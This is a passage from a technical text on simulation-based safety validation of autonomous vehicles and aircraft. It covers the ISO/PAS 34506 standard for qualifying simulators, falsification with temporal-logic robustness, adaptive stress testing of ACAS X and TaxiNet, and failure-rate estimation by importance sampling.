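Until 2026 there was no internationally agreed method for judging whether a simulator was good enough for this kind of testing, according to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*. ISO/PAS 34506:2026 provides one. (PAS stands for publicly available specification, a type of document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard.) It qualifies what it calls virtual test environments at three levels:

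| Level | Example of a question about the cut-in |
|---|---|
| Performance of the simulation environment | Does the simulated car brake like the real one? |
| Process of developing it | Did the developers test the new tyre model before they released it? |
| Usage of it | Did the test team stay within the speeds and weather that the track comparison covered? |

The questions are illustrations, not the document's wording, but they show why good performance alone is not enough. An accurate simulator can still give a worthless result if the test team uses it outside its valid range, or if it replaces a 3-second lane change with a 0.15-second one without warning. A careful development process is not enough either, because it does not prove that the finished simulator matches a real road.

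The project's two leaders, Benoit Anctil of Transport Canada and Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick, had worked on the problem for several years. In *Investigating approaches for qualifying virtual testing platforms for automated vehicle certification* (2022), they and their colleagues selected safety measures, developed a method for comparing virtual and real results, and checked it with track tests at a Transport Canada site. They then drafted a qualification procedure and planned a pilot study to test whether others could reproduce the approach. *Cross-Domain Safety Assurance for Automated Transport Systems* (2023), from Khastgir's group at WMG, University of Warwick, recommended a qualification process for virtual tests of vehicles on land, in the air and at sea.

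The new document focuses on automated driving, but Highways News reports that its principles could also apply to aviation and shipping. Manufacturers can use it to support the evidence they submit under the new UN regulation for driverless vehicles, but it does not replace the regulation's requirements. Daniel Quirke of the driving-software company Wayve, which contributed to the document, hopes it will develop further to cover the latest simulation methods. His comment suggests that the first edition does not fully cover neural simulators.

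## Searching for failures by optimization

A developer with a specification, a scenario file and a validated simulator still has to choose which cases to run. The cut-in grid had 1,280 cases for three parameters, and there are far more if the other car can also change speed during the run. If its acceleration is set to one of five values every half second for 10 seconds, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, possible sequences. Falsification uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next one. Most runs pass, and a pass/fail result doesn't distinguish a near miss from a safe run, so the search needs a score for how close each run came to failing.

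With such a score, or cost function, falsification becomes a minimization problem. Less safe runs have lower costs, so the search looks for the sequence of disturbances with the lowest cost and can stop once the cost falls below the failure threshold. For collision avoidance, Corso and colleagues describe the smallest distance between the vehicles as a common choice of cost. A specification with several conditions and deadlines needs a more general cost function.

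### Scoring a cut-in with signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Its formulas combine inequalities with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬), and with operators such as "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇), which can carry a time window in seconds. A requirement for the cut-in might be

□[0,3] (gap ≥ 2) ∧ ◇[0,3] (closing speed ≤ 1)

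In words, the gap must stay at 2 metres or more for 3 seconds, and at some point in those 3 seconds the closing speed must fall to 1 metre per second or less.

The robustness of a run measures how far it is from breaking the requirement. It is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if the run violates it. The calculation starts with the margin of each inequality at each moment. "Always" takes the lowest margin in its window and "eventually" takes the highest. "And" takes the lower of two values, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign.

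Controller A from the earlier 20-metre cut-in starts braking at 6 metres per second squared after 0.9 seconds, and stops braking when the two speeds match:

| Time (seconds) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (metres) | 20 | 15 | 10.0 | 6.1 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Gap − 2 | 18 | 13 | 8.0 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Closing speed (m/s) | 10 | 10 | 9.4 | 6.4 | 3.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
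| 1 − closing speed | −9 | −9 | −8.4 | −5.4 | −2.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

The "always" part scores 0.7, the lowest value in its row, and the "eventually" part scores 1, the highest in its row. The robustness is the lower of the two, 0.7, so controller A passes narrowly. Controller B, which hits the other car, scores −2. If the search raises the closing speed from 10 to 11 metres per second, controller A's score also drops to −2, so the search has found a counterexample.

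The example also shows a weakness of robustness, which compares metres with metres per second as if they were the same unit. The problem is worse when the numbers differ greatly in size. One benchmark for an automatic gearbox requires that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute, the car must stay below a speed of 35 for the first 4 seconds. To violate this requirement, a search has to keep the engine slow while making the car go fast. In a run that peaks at 3,500 revolutions per minute and a speed of 25, the engine value is 500 and the speed value is 10. The score is the larger of the two, so making the car go faster does not change it. Testers can rescale the quantities, but Corso and colleagues point out that this requires knowing their ranges in advance, which may not be possible.

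### Ways to search

**Random sampling** needs only a simulator that can run a given case. It does not use the score to choose cases, so when failures are rare, most runs find none. It is still a necessary baseline, because a sophisticated search that does no better is not worth using.

**Evolutionary search** keeps a population of test cases. It combines the cases with the lowest scores, changes some values at random, runs the new cases and repeats. It can handle very large sets of inputs, including mixtures of numbers, such as speeds, and categories, such as types of weather. But it isn't guaranteed to find the lowest score, and the population can settle around one mediocre case. A related method, simulated annealing, changes one case at a time and sometimes accepts a worse one to escape such a dead end.

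**Bayesian optimization** fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next run, either where the model predicts a low score or where its predictions are least certain. This suits slow simulators and tests whose results vary from run to run. The usual model, a Gaussian process, becomes impractical with many parameters or many runs.

**Path planning** methods search for failures by extending partial scenarios. One such method, the rapidly exploring random tree, stores the situations reached so far, picks a new target situation at random, and extends the tree towards it from the nearest stored one. If 4 seconds of driving have brought two cars close together, the search can try many continuations from there instead of starting over. But it needs access to the simulator's internal state and a way to restore or replay that state exactly, which a simulator with varying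 results cannot offer. Long scenarios can also require very large trees.

Reinforcement learning trains an adversary that observes the situation and chooses the next disturbance, such as making another car brake. The adversary earns a higher reward for less safe outcomes. The method can handle randomness, and many versions need only a simulator that can restart and step forward. Corso and colleagues warn that it may need many runs and that training can be complicated and brittle.

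**Gradients** show directly which change would lower the score fastest. For controller A, with a starting gap g and a closing speed v, the robustness near the original case is

ρ = g − 0.9v − v²/12 − 2

At v = 10, the slope with respect to v is −2.57, so raising the closing speed by about 0.3 metres per second is enough to violate the requirement. Random sampling might need many runs to find this violation. But to compute the slope, the tester needs a differentiable simulator, one that can calculate how a small change in its inputs affects the whole run, and must be able to differentiate the controller too. Gradients also help little where the software makes abrupt decisions, such as reassigning a car from one lane to another, and following them can leave the search in a local minimum.

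### Falsification tools and the ARCH competition

The toolboxes S-TaLiRo and Breach automate this loop. The engineer supplies a model of the system, a temporal logic requirement and the allowed range of each input. The tool describes each input signal by a few values at fixed times, simulates the system, computes the robustness and uses an optimizer to choose new values. VerifAI works with scenarios written in Scenic and adds tools for analysing failures and retraining neural networks.

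Several newer tools build on S-TaLiRo or Breach, and the annual ARCH competition compares them on shared models. In the latest edition, Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, give results for eight tools. Each tool tried to violate each requirement ten times, with a nominal limit of 1,500 simulations per attempt. One requirement says that a car with an automatic gearbox must stay below a speed of 120 for 20 seconds, whatever the throttle and brake do. With inputs that could change only at fixed intervals, the results were:

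| Method | Successes in 10 attempts | Mean simulations in successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sampling | 0 | – |
| ARIsTEO (searches a faster approximate model) | 0 | – |
| ATheNA (simulated annealing with hand-written hints) | 0 | – |
| Ψ-TaLiRo, Bayesian optimization | 5 | 1,132 |
| ForeSee (tree search over parts of the formula) | 8 | 473 |
| Ψ-TaLiRo, Part-X (divides up the input space) | 10 | 31 |
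| CRLFal (reinforcement learning) | 10 | 31 |
| GLLMPro (a language model proposes inputs) | 10 | 1 |

GLLMPro used OpenAI's GPT-5 to generate inputs and found a failure in its first simulation every time. The prompt kept the original signal names, so GPT-5 could presumably infer that full throttle and no braking would make the car go fast. Such inferences may be harder when testing a learned controller whose weaknesses have no obvious physical explanation.

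The ranking of the tools changes with the model being tested. On a pacemaker model, ForeSee found no failures in ten attempts, while random sampling found one in six of its ten. For a neural network that positions a levitating magnet, random sampling found a failure in all ten attempts, using 277 simulations on average. When the organisers allowed the magnet a slightly larger error, random sampling succeeded in only four attempts and ForeSee in five, while GLLMPro still succeeded in every attempt.

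Khandait and colleagues do not name a best tool. The simulation counts leave out much of the work, such as the hints that ATheNA's developers wrote after studying each model. The tools also had different simulation limits. The Bayesian version of Ψ-TaLiRo had to share 1,500 simulations among all the requirements for a model, while Part-X could use up to 2,000. The models are much simpler than a complete driving system.

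### TaxiNet

TaxiNet, an experimental system from Boeing, steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway. A neural network looks at images from a camera on the right wing and estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its heading is off. A hand-written controller then steers. (*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a 24-layer network and applies formal verification to the system, which a later section compares with testing.)

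Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested it with VerifAI and the flight simulator X-Plane. Boeing did not tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they did not know in advance where the gaps were. They varied six things:

- the distance along the runway, up to 2,000 metres
- the distance from the centreline, up to 8 metres on either side
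- the heading, up to 30 degrees off
- the type of cloud
- the amount of rain
- the time of day, from 6 am to 6 pm

Each run lasted 30 seconds. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Because many runs started farther away, the researchers changed the requirement to ◇[0,10] □ (distance ≤ 1.5), which requires the aircraft to come within 1.5 metres in the first 10 seconds and then stay there.

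Random sampling was enough to find failures. TaxiNet met the requirement in only 55.2% of over 4,000 runs and left the runway in 9.1%. To find out why, the researchers plotted robustness against each parameter. TaxiNet consistently failed in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off the runway about 1,450 metres along, where another runway crossed it and hid the markings.

A third problem, harder to explain, was that TaxiNet performed badly between 2 and 3 pm under a clear sky, although the images were bright and it did very well at noon. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and was much fainter under cloud. They repeated the test with shadows switched off in the simulator, and the erratic afternoon results disappeared. When they reran the failed runs with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates, the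 aircraft always met the requirement, so the fault was in the network and not in the steering.

The researchers then trained new versions on images from the simulator, keeping the training set the same size:

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random draws from the test scenario | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread draws from the test scenario | 83% | 0.6% |
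| Extra images from the runway's start and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and cloud. With the extra images, the aircraft mostly stayed on the runway at the crossing, but it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline there. The version trained on these images also did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway.

Adding failures to the training data could even lower the score. The researchers took the version that scored 82%, enlarged its training set by 20%, and trained it further. More images from the general scenario raised the score to 85%. Images from failures that a search had found left it at 82%, and images of the crossing alone lowered it to 73%. A developer who retrains on each counterexample has to rerun the whole test campaign, because the new version may fail where the old one passed.

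TaxiNet improved in the simulator, but the new training images and the test runs came from the same scenario description and the same runway, so the results do not show how it would perform at another airport or on a real runway. Fremont and colleagues call a 14% failure rate clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, although TaxiNet was only a prototype.

### Baidu Apollo

Kim, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SafePlanner*, searched for failures in a much larger system, version 7.0 of Baidu's Apollo driving software. They focused on the planner, which decides where the car should go. The planner is largely structured code rather than a single neural network, so they could read the code to see which situations it distinguishes, such as following a lane or turning at a traffic light. They combined 30 possible transitions between these situations with the behaviour of one other vehicle,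 which might cut in or slow down, to produce 712 starting scenarios. An evolutionary search expanded these into 20,635 tests.

The search used a score that combined the average distance to the other vehicle with how far the car strayed from the lane's centre and direction. It did not use STL. A run failed if the car collided, stood still for too long or did not complete its mission, for example by missing its destination.

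The tests produced 520 failures, which Kim and colleagues sorted into 156 distinct cases and traced to 15 causes. Twenty failures were collisions after another vehicle cut in. The starting positions and speeds were safe, but a later cut-in can still be too abrupt for any driver, so some of these collisions may have been unavoidable.

Many of the other failures were ordinary software faults. In one, the planner allowed a lane change only if the centres of the two lanes were at most 3.8 metres apart. On the test map they were 3.88 metres apart, so the car stayed in its lane and missed its turn, without telling the driver why. Kim and colleagues patched four of the 15 causes, which eliminated 186 of the 520 failures with no apparent side effects.

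In a separate nine-hour comparison, random testing found 4 distinct faults and the full method found 10. Removing either the systematic scenarios or the evolutionary search reduced the total to 7. Both parts seem to help, though the results could differ on a repeat run because the search uses random steps.

### When the search finds nothing

An unsuccessful search proves little, as the gearbox example shows. Random sampling never exceeded the speed limit in 15,000 simulations, while GLLMPro needed only one simulation to exceed it. By the arithmetic for failure-free miles, 15,000 failure-free random runs show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.02% of such inputs fail. That may be true even though some inputs do fail.

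Failure-free runs from an optimizer do not support even this bound, because the optimizer chooses each run based on earlier ones. The runs may all be near the same local minimum while a failure exists somewhere else.

Part-X is meant to fill this gap by estimating what share of the input space leads to failure. For one requirement on a line of five cars, it found no failures and reported an upper bound of zero on that share, but CRLFal and ForeSee each found violations of the same requirement in eight of ten attempts. For another requirement on the same cars, Part-X found failures in all ten attempts and still reported an upper bound of zero. Its bounds depend on a statistical model fitted to the runs, and that model can apparently miss small failing regions.

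The most relevant case for flight is a model of the F-16's ground collision avoidance system. Part-X found no crash, while four other methods each found one in all ten attempts. The organisers' checking program did not yet support this model, so it could not confirm these results. No method found a violation of the requirement for a steam condenser controlled by a neural network, but because a method can miss failures that others find, this is not enough to conclude that the condenser is safe.

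A developer can make an unsuccessful search more informative by reporting the lowest robustness it found, repeating it from different starting points, and running it on an older version of the controller with a known fault. If the search misses that fault, its failure to find others is weak evidence that they do not exist.

### Signs of a badly posed search

An optimizer that has found a weak spot and keeps returning to it produces near-identical counterexamples. In the TaxiNet study, one search gradually shifted its sampling towards failures. After about 1,200 runs, it placed the aircraft between 1,400 and 1,600 metres along the runway about 79% of the time, compared with 10% under uniform sampling. This is useful for collecting examples of the runway crossing, but they all represent one problem. The tester can group failures by cause, as Kim and colleagues did, or penalise new cases that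 resemble old ones.

Implausible counterexamples usually mean that the search ranges or the specification is wrong. If a search allows any gap from 5 to 100 metres and any speeds from 15 to 36 metres per second, the lowest score occurs at a gap of 5 metres and a closing speed of 21 metres per second. No controller could avoid that collision, as in the earlier 3-metre example. TaxiNet would have had a similar problem under Boeing's original requirement, because an aircraft that starts 5 metres from the centreline violates it before the network acts. Besides changing the requirement, the researchers limited the starting positions so that the aircraft could always reach the centreline in time.

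For the cut-in, the tester can count only collisions that a reference driver model avoids, or penalise manoeuvres by the other car that break traffic law. Some counterexamples will still be possible but extremely unlikely. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, point out that traditional falsification ignores how probable its failures are. Some searches therefore add the likelihood of the disturbances to the score.

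## Searching for the most likely failure with adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing (AST) scores a sequence of disturbances by whether it ends in failure and how probable it is, so it looks for the most likely failure instead of the worst one. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) explains that in many settings a tester can almost always reach some failure. That failure may be unavoidable, like the 3-metre cut-in, but scoring probability steers the search away from such cases.

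### The formulation

Lee and colleagues describe the search as a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made in sequence, where each decision changes the situation and earns a reward. The controller under test is part of the simulated world. The decisions belong to the adversary, which chooses the next disturbance x. Its reward at each step is

- R_E, a constant of zero or more, if the run ends in a failure
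- −d if the run ends without a failure, where d measures how far the run was from one
- log p(x | s) at every other step, where p(x | s) is the probability of disturbance x in situation s.

The simulator needs only three functions: reset, advance by one step, and report whether the run is over. After each step it must also return the probability of the disturbance and whether a failure occurred.

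Suppose a car has just cut in, and in each of the next three seconds it brakes hard with probability 0.01, moderately with probability 0.09 and not at all with probability 0.90. The controlled car collides only if the other car brakes hard in the first second, or at least moderately in both of the first two.

| Braking in seconds 1, 2 and 3 | Probability | Sum of natural logs | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
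| None, none, none | 0.729 | −0.32 | No |
| Hard, none, none | 0.0081 | −4.82 | Yes |
| Moderate, moderate, none | 0.0073 | −4.92 | Yes |
| Hard, hard, hard | 0.000001 | −13.82 | Yes |

The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its three steps, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. Because a higher probability always has a higher logarithm, the failing path with the highest sum is also the most probable failing path. In this example, that path is a single hard braking in the first second. A search for the most violent collision would favour three seconds of hard braking, which is 8,100 times less likely.

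The penalty for missing has to be large. If R_E is 0 and the uneventful run misses by 2 metres, that run scores −2.32, which is higher than every collision in the table. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) therefore deducts 10,000 points for a miss, plus 1,000 for each metre of distance. The distance term guides the search before it has found any failure. Once a run fails, only its probability counts, so a light scrape scores the same as an equally likely fatal crash.

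### Two solvers, and simulators that hide their state

**Monte Carlo tree search** builds a tree of disturbance sequences and repeats four steps:

1. Start at the root and follow disturbances already in the tree. At each branch, take the one with the highest Q + c√(ln N / n), where Q is the average reward that followed it, N is the number of visits to this situation and n is the number of times the search has tried this disturbance.
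2. On reaching a new situation, add it to the tree.
3. Finish the run with random disturbances.
4. Update Q along the whole path.

The square-root term adds more to the scores of disturbances that have been tried less often. Lee and colleagues used c = 100. With that value and 100 visits, a disturbance tried 80 times with an average reward of −60 scores −36. One tried only 5 times with an average of −90 scores 6, so the search tries it next. If disturbances can take any value, the search could keep adding new ones and never return to the old ones. Lee and colleagues prevent this by limiting the number of branches, to about 25 after 100 visits.

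Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose disturbances based on the current situation. Unlike tree search, the network can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones. Koren and Kochenderfer's earlier network needed the simulator's internal state and a new training run for every starting condition. The version in their 2019 paper, *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, needs neither.

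Some simulators and controllers do not expose their internal state. The FAA, for example, supplied its collision avoidance software to Lee and colleagues as a compiled program. The adversary can then choose the seeds that start the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds in the same order reproduce the same run, so to return to second 12, the search resets the simulator and replays the first 12 seeds. Because neighbouring seeds are unrelated, the search cannot make small adjustments, such as moving from seed 500 to seed 501 to get slightly harder braking. The method also fails if any randomness is outside the seed's control, as in some of the flaky simulators described earlier.

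### Stress tests of TCAS and ACAS X

Large airliners carry a collision avoidance system that tells the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The FAA developed ACAS X to replace the established system, TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System). Lee and colleagues tested prototypes as part of the ACAS X validation team. Neither system is a neural network, but AST does not depend on how a controller works inside.

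Each search began from one encounter and varied how the pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow. Lincoln Laboratory's encounter model supplied the probabilities. The simulated pilots obeyed every instruction, responding to the first after 5 seconds and to later ones after 3 seconds. A failure was a near mid-air collision, as defined earlier for simulation.

| Search | Encounters searched | Near mid-air collisions found |
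|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, two aircraft | 100 | In 18 encounters |
| ACAS X, three aircraft | 100 | In 25 encounters |
| ACAS X fails and TCAS does not | 2,700 | 28 paths, from 10 encounters |
| TCAS fails and ACAS X does not | 2,700 | 39 paths, from 22 encounters |

Adaptive stress testing found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, while random sampling found none with the same computing time. The 18% is not a failure rate, because the search chose the pilots' moves to bring the aircraft together. The other 82 encounters may not have been safe either, since the search could have missed collisions.

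Several of the failures resulted from timing. In one, the system told the first aircraft to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before its pilot reacted, so the first aircraft began its climb from below the other. In some of the three-aircraft encounters, every aircraft received contradictory coordination messages and none moved out of the way. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem, so the search had independently found a real design flaw.

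The last two rows of the table come from differential testing, which looks for cases where one system fails and the other does not. Two copies of the simulator run on the same seeds, one with each system. The adversary earns R_E if the tested system fails and loses R_E if the baseline fails. The reward also includes the miss distances and the log-probabilities of both runs.

Lee and colleagues find it reassuring that the search found 39% more failures for TCAS than for ACAS X, which agrees with earlier comparisons based on random sampling. The number of starting encounters (22 against 10) is probably a better comparison, because the search kept the ten best paths from each start and some may be near-copies. Neither figure measures how much safer ACAS X is than TCAS. Simulations of large encounter sets are better suited to that, and they estimated that the probability of a near mid-air collision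 was 17% to 54% lower with ACAS X.

The individual cases are more useful to a designer. In one, two aircraft were approaching each other at high vertical speed. ACAS X told both to level off, but they crossed in altitude before the pilots could respond. It then strengthened the same instructions, which brought the aircraft back together. TCAS gave no instruction and the aircraft avoided a near mid-air collision. ACAS X tends to alert later to reduce unnecessary alerts, which can hurt when aircraft climb or descend fast. The aviation standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018, and Lee and colleagues report that their results contributed to its certification case. (A later section compares tests of ACAS X with formal proofs about it.)

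### A car at a pedestrian crossing

Koren and colleagues moved the method to driving. Their test car used a simple rule-based driver and approached a crossing at about 11 metres per second. The adversary controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors. They compared the two solvers from three starting positions, where a reward closer to zero means a less unusual path to a collision:

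| Start | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, deep learning | Reward, tree search | Reward, deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 metres from the lane's centre | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 metres from the lane's centre | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1,610 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

Deep learning found the better path every time. The claim that it needed less than 1% of the steps tree search needed is true only for the first and third rows. Each tree search figure is the average for one run multiplied by 100, to represent the effort needed for confidence in the result. A single tree search from the second start took about 18,500 steps to find a collision, far fewer than the network needed.

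Only the second of the three starting conditions exposed a fault in the car, which ignored pedestrians until they were in the road. The pedestrian was to blame for the collisions in the other two. Koren and colleagues suggest counting only collisions for which the car is responsible.

### An aircraft that taxis by camera

In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) tested a neural network that steered a simulated Cessna along a taxiway using one camera image per second, each only 8 by 16 pixels. The task was similar to TaxiNet's. In 400 ordinary simulations with random starts, the aircraft was never much more than a metre from the centreline after 20 seconds.

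Even these small images have 128 pixels to disturb at every step, so Julian and colleagues had the adversary choose only the largest permitted change to any pixel and whether to push the steering left or right. Marabou, a neural network verification tool, then computed the pattern of pixel changes within that limit that moved the steering furthest in the chosen direction.

A run counted as a failure if the aircraft strayed 10 metres from the centreline. With pixel changes of 3.5% of the brightness range, constantly pushing the steering one way did not cause a failure, but AST found that steering first one way and then sharply back caused one in 21 seconds. The aircraft crossed the centreline at a gap between the painted dashes. When the researchers replayed the disturbances from other starting points, only runs that crossed at a gap reached the taxiway's edge, which points to a specific weakness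 that engineers can work on.

The claim that these were the most likely image disturbances is weaker. In the probability model, a disturbance's likelihood depended only on its largest pixel change, so Marabou's constructed pattern counted as just as likely as random noise of the same size. Yet when the researchers drew 5,000 random patterns at each step and used the strongest, the aircraft never strayed more than 5 metres.

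The search also missed failures that were more likely under its own model. With two possible disturbances, tree search found a failure with a log-likelihood of −148. With six, including the original two, it should have done at least as well, but it returned −250. Deep learning reached −167 with the same six. A developer can therefore claim only that a failure is the most likely one found so far, and should try different solvers and settings.

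### When the probabilities are wrong

Even a perfect search can rank failures incorrectly if the disturbance model is wrong. Suppose the true probability of hard braking in the three-second example is 0.005, half the modeled value, and the probability of no braking is 0.905. The probability of the path with one hard braking then drops to 0.0041. The path with two moderate brakings stays at 0.0073 and becomes the most likely failure, so the developer would fix it first.

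Both applications had errors of this kind. In Koren and colleagues' model, pedestrians kept to their course on average whatever the car did, but many real pedestrians would stop. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their model overstated the likelihood of sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft, because it left out the traffic alerts that warn pilots beforehand.

The reward can also distort the ranking. Koren and colleagues replaced each step's log-probability with −log(1 + M), where M measures how far the disturbance is from the average (for a single quantity, the number of standard deviations). Under this formula, the penalty is 1.6 for a single deviation of 4 and 2.2 in total for two deviations of 2, so the single deviation scores better. Under the normal distribution they assumed for the pedestrian, the two smaller deviations are about 55 times as likely.

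### Settling on one type of failure

AST also tends to find the same type of failure repeatedly. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* used AST to find 25 failures involving two cars and two pedestrians, and in all 25 a pedestrian came too close to a car that had stopped. Adding a reward for paths unlike those already found produced 15 failures of that type, 4 in which the car braked too little for a pedestrian, and 6 in which the second car followed the first too closely.

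A separate experiment counted a collision only if the car had broken the RSS rules. This rule removes many unavoidable collisions, but the choice of RSS parameters affects which failures the search finds. In most of the failures it found, the car responded improperly for more than a quarter of the run.

### From one failure to a sample of failures

Finding the most likely failure does not give the failure rate. In the three-second example, 15 of the 27 possible sequences end in a collision, with a total probability of 0.019, more than twice that of the most likely one. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that no other failure can be more likely than the one at the top. This bounds each failure separately, not their sum. It limits the total here to 15 × 0.0081, or 12%, but with trillions of possible sequences the limit is useless. For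 continuous disturbances, the reported value is a probability density, which is not even the probability of a single path. (The next section covers how to estimate the rate.)

AST is still in use, including for maritime systems in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026). Newer methods draw many failures, each as often as its probability warrants. The target distribution is

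p*(x) ∝ p(x) if x leads to a failure, and 0 otherwise.

In the example, 53% of the samples would begin with hard braking and 47% with moderate braking, so the developer would see both problems. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) treats this as Bayesian inference, with failure as the observed event.

*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) uses a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic examples, as in many image generators. The method, DiFS, first simulates ordinary disturbances. It then trains the network on the runs that came closest to failure, uses it to generate disturbances that come closer still, and repeats until enough of the runs fail.

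They compared it with AST and the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits a simpler distribution to the worst runs. Coverage here is the share of 1,000 known failures that had at least one generated run close by:

| Method | F-16 ground collision avoidance: coverage | F-16: samples that failed | Simulated lunar lander: coverage | Lander: samples that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiFS | 98% | 69% | 88% | 67% |
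| Cross-entropy | 34% | 42% | – | 0% |
| AST | 0.2% | 41% | 3% | 91% |

AST's low coverage is expected because it searches for a single path. On the lander, it produced failures more reliably than DiFS, but AST's failures were nearly all alike. DiFS used 100,000 simulations for each of these systems. At the F-16's failure probability of 0.00011, the same number of random runs would produce only about 11 failures.

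Measuring coverage requires a large set of known failures, which takes a lot of computation to collect. Collecting the set for the lander took 2 billion random simulations, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core. These methods matter most when failures are too rare for random sampling, and in those cases nobody can check coverage this way.

DiFS assumes a fixed starting situation. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) trained similar models to generate sensor errors that cause collisions at a junction from any starting positions and speeds. To check one of the four models, they ran 707 million random simulations and found 1,028 collisions. They chose a sensor noise level that would give a reasonable failure rate, so the generated errors are realistic only if real sensors are equally noisy.

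*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) warns that failures found in a simulator often do not occur in the real system. Its method uses a few tests of the target system to correct the simulator's predictions, then selects further tests that are realistic and different from one another. On driving and robot tasks, the method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods.

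## Estimating how often the controller fails

A collection of failures does not show how often they would happen in service. The most direct way to find out is plain simulation, in which the developer draws cases at random from the exposure distribution (the assumed probability of each situation in real operation), runs them and counts the failures. If k of n runs fail, the estimate of the failure probability P is k/n, with a relative standard error of

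√((1 − P) / (nP))

Reducing the error to 10% therefore takes 100(1 − P)/P runs, or about 100/P when failures are rare. This means the developer needs about 100 failed runs.

Suppose that the severity x of a cut-in (closing speed divided by gap) follows an exponential distribution with a rate of 6, and that the controller collides whenever x exceeds 2, which leaves less than half a second to collision. This is rougher traffic than in the earlier catalog example, with a mean severity of 0.17 per second instead of 0.05, and no real controller would cope with every case below 2. But the numbers keep the arithmetic simple:

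P = e^(−6 × 2) = e^(−12) ≈ 0.0000061

The collision rate is about 6.1 per million cut-ins, so estimating it by plain simulation takes about 16 million runs. At 10 seconds of computing time per run, that would take one processor five years.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws dangerous cases more often than they occur and then corrects for the difference. Let p(x) be the exposure distribution and q(x) the distribution from which the developer draws cases instead. The failure probability is an average over p, and multiplying and dividing by q turns it into an average over q:

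P = ∫ 1{x fails} p(x) dx = ∫ 1{x fails} [p(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx

The ratio L(x) = p(x)/q(x) is the weight of a run. A case that comes up 1,000 times too often gets a weight of 1/1,000. The estimate adds up the weights of the failing runs and divides by the number of all runs:

P̂ = (1/n) Σ 1{xᵢ fails} L(xᵢ)

This equals P on average, provided that every failure possible under p is also possible under q. Its variance is

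Var(P̂) = (1/n) (E_q[1{x fails} L(x)²] − P²)

where E_q is the average over q. The variance is small when failures are common under q and have similar weights.

In the cut-in example, the developer might draw x from an exponential distribution with a rate of 0.5. The weight is then

L(x) = 6e^(−6x) / 0.5e^(−0.5x) = 12e^(−5.5x)

Now 37% of the runs end in a collision, but each collision has a weight of at most 0.0002. The average in the variance formula becomes

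∫₂^∞ 72e^(−11.5x) dx = (72/11.5) e^(−23) ≈ 17P²

so the variance is 16P²/n. A relative error of 10% takes 1,600 runs, about 10,000 times fewer than plain simulation. Other rates give very different results:

| Rate of the sampling distribution | Mean severity | Runs that fail | Runs needed for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (ordinary traffic) | 0.17 | 0.0006% | 16 million |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25% | 54,000 |
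| 0.5 | 2 | 37% | 1,600 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 90% | 6,600 |

Nearly every run in the last row fails, but the estimate is worse than with a rate of 0.5. Most of those cut-ins are so violent that they would almost never occur, so their weights are close to zero and the estimate depends mostly on a few milder failures.

The ideal q is the distribution p* from the previous section, which contains only failures. Every run drawn from it would fail and have the same weight, P, so a single run would give the exact answer. Developers can't use p* directly, because computing the weights requires P, the number they want to estimate, but several methods try to approximate p*.

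### Cross-entropy and splitting

The cross-entropy method picks q from a simple family, such as the exponential distributions, and improves it in rounds. (Cross-entropy is the measure of mismatch between q and the ideal distribution that the method tries to minimise.) Each round has three steps:

1. Draw cases from the current q and run them.
2. Keep the most dangerous 10%, or all the failures if more than 10% failed.
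3. Refit q to the cases kept, using their weights so that realistic cases count for more.

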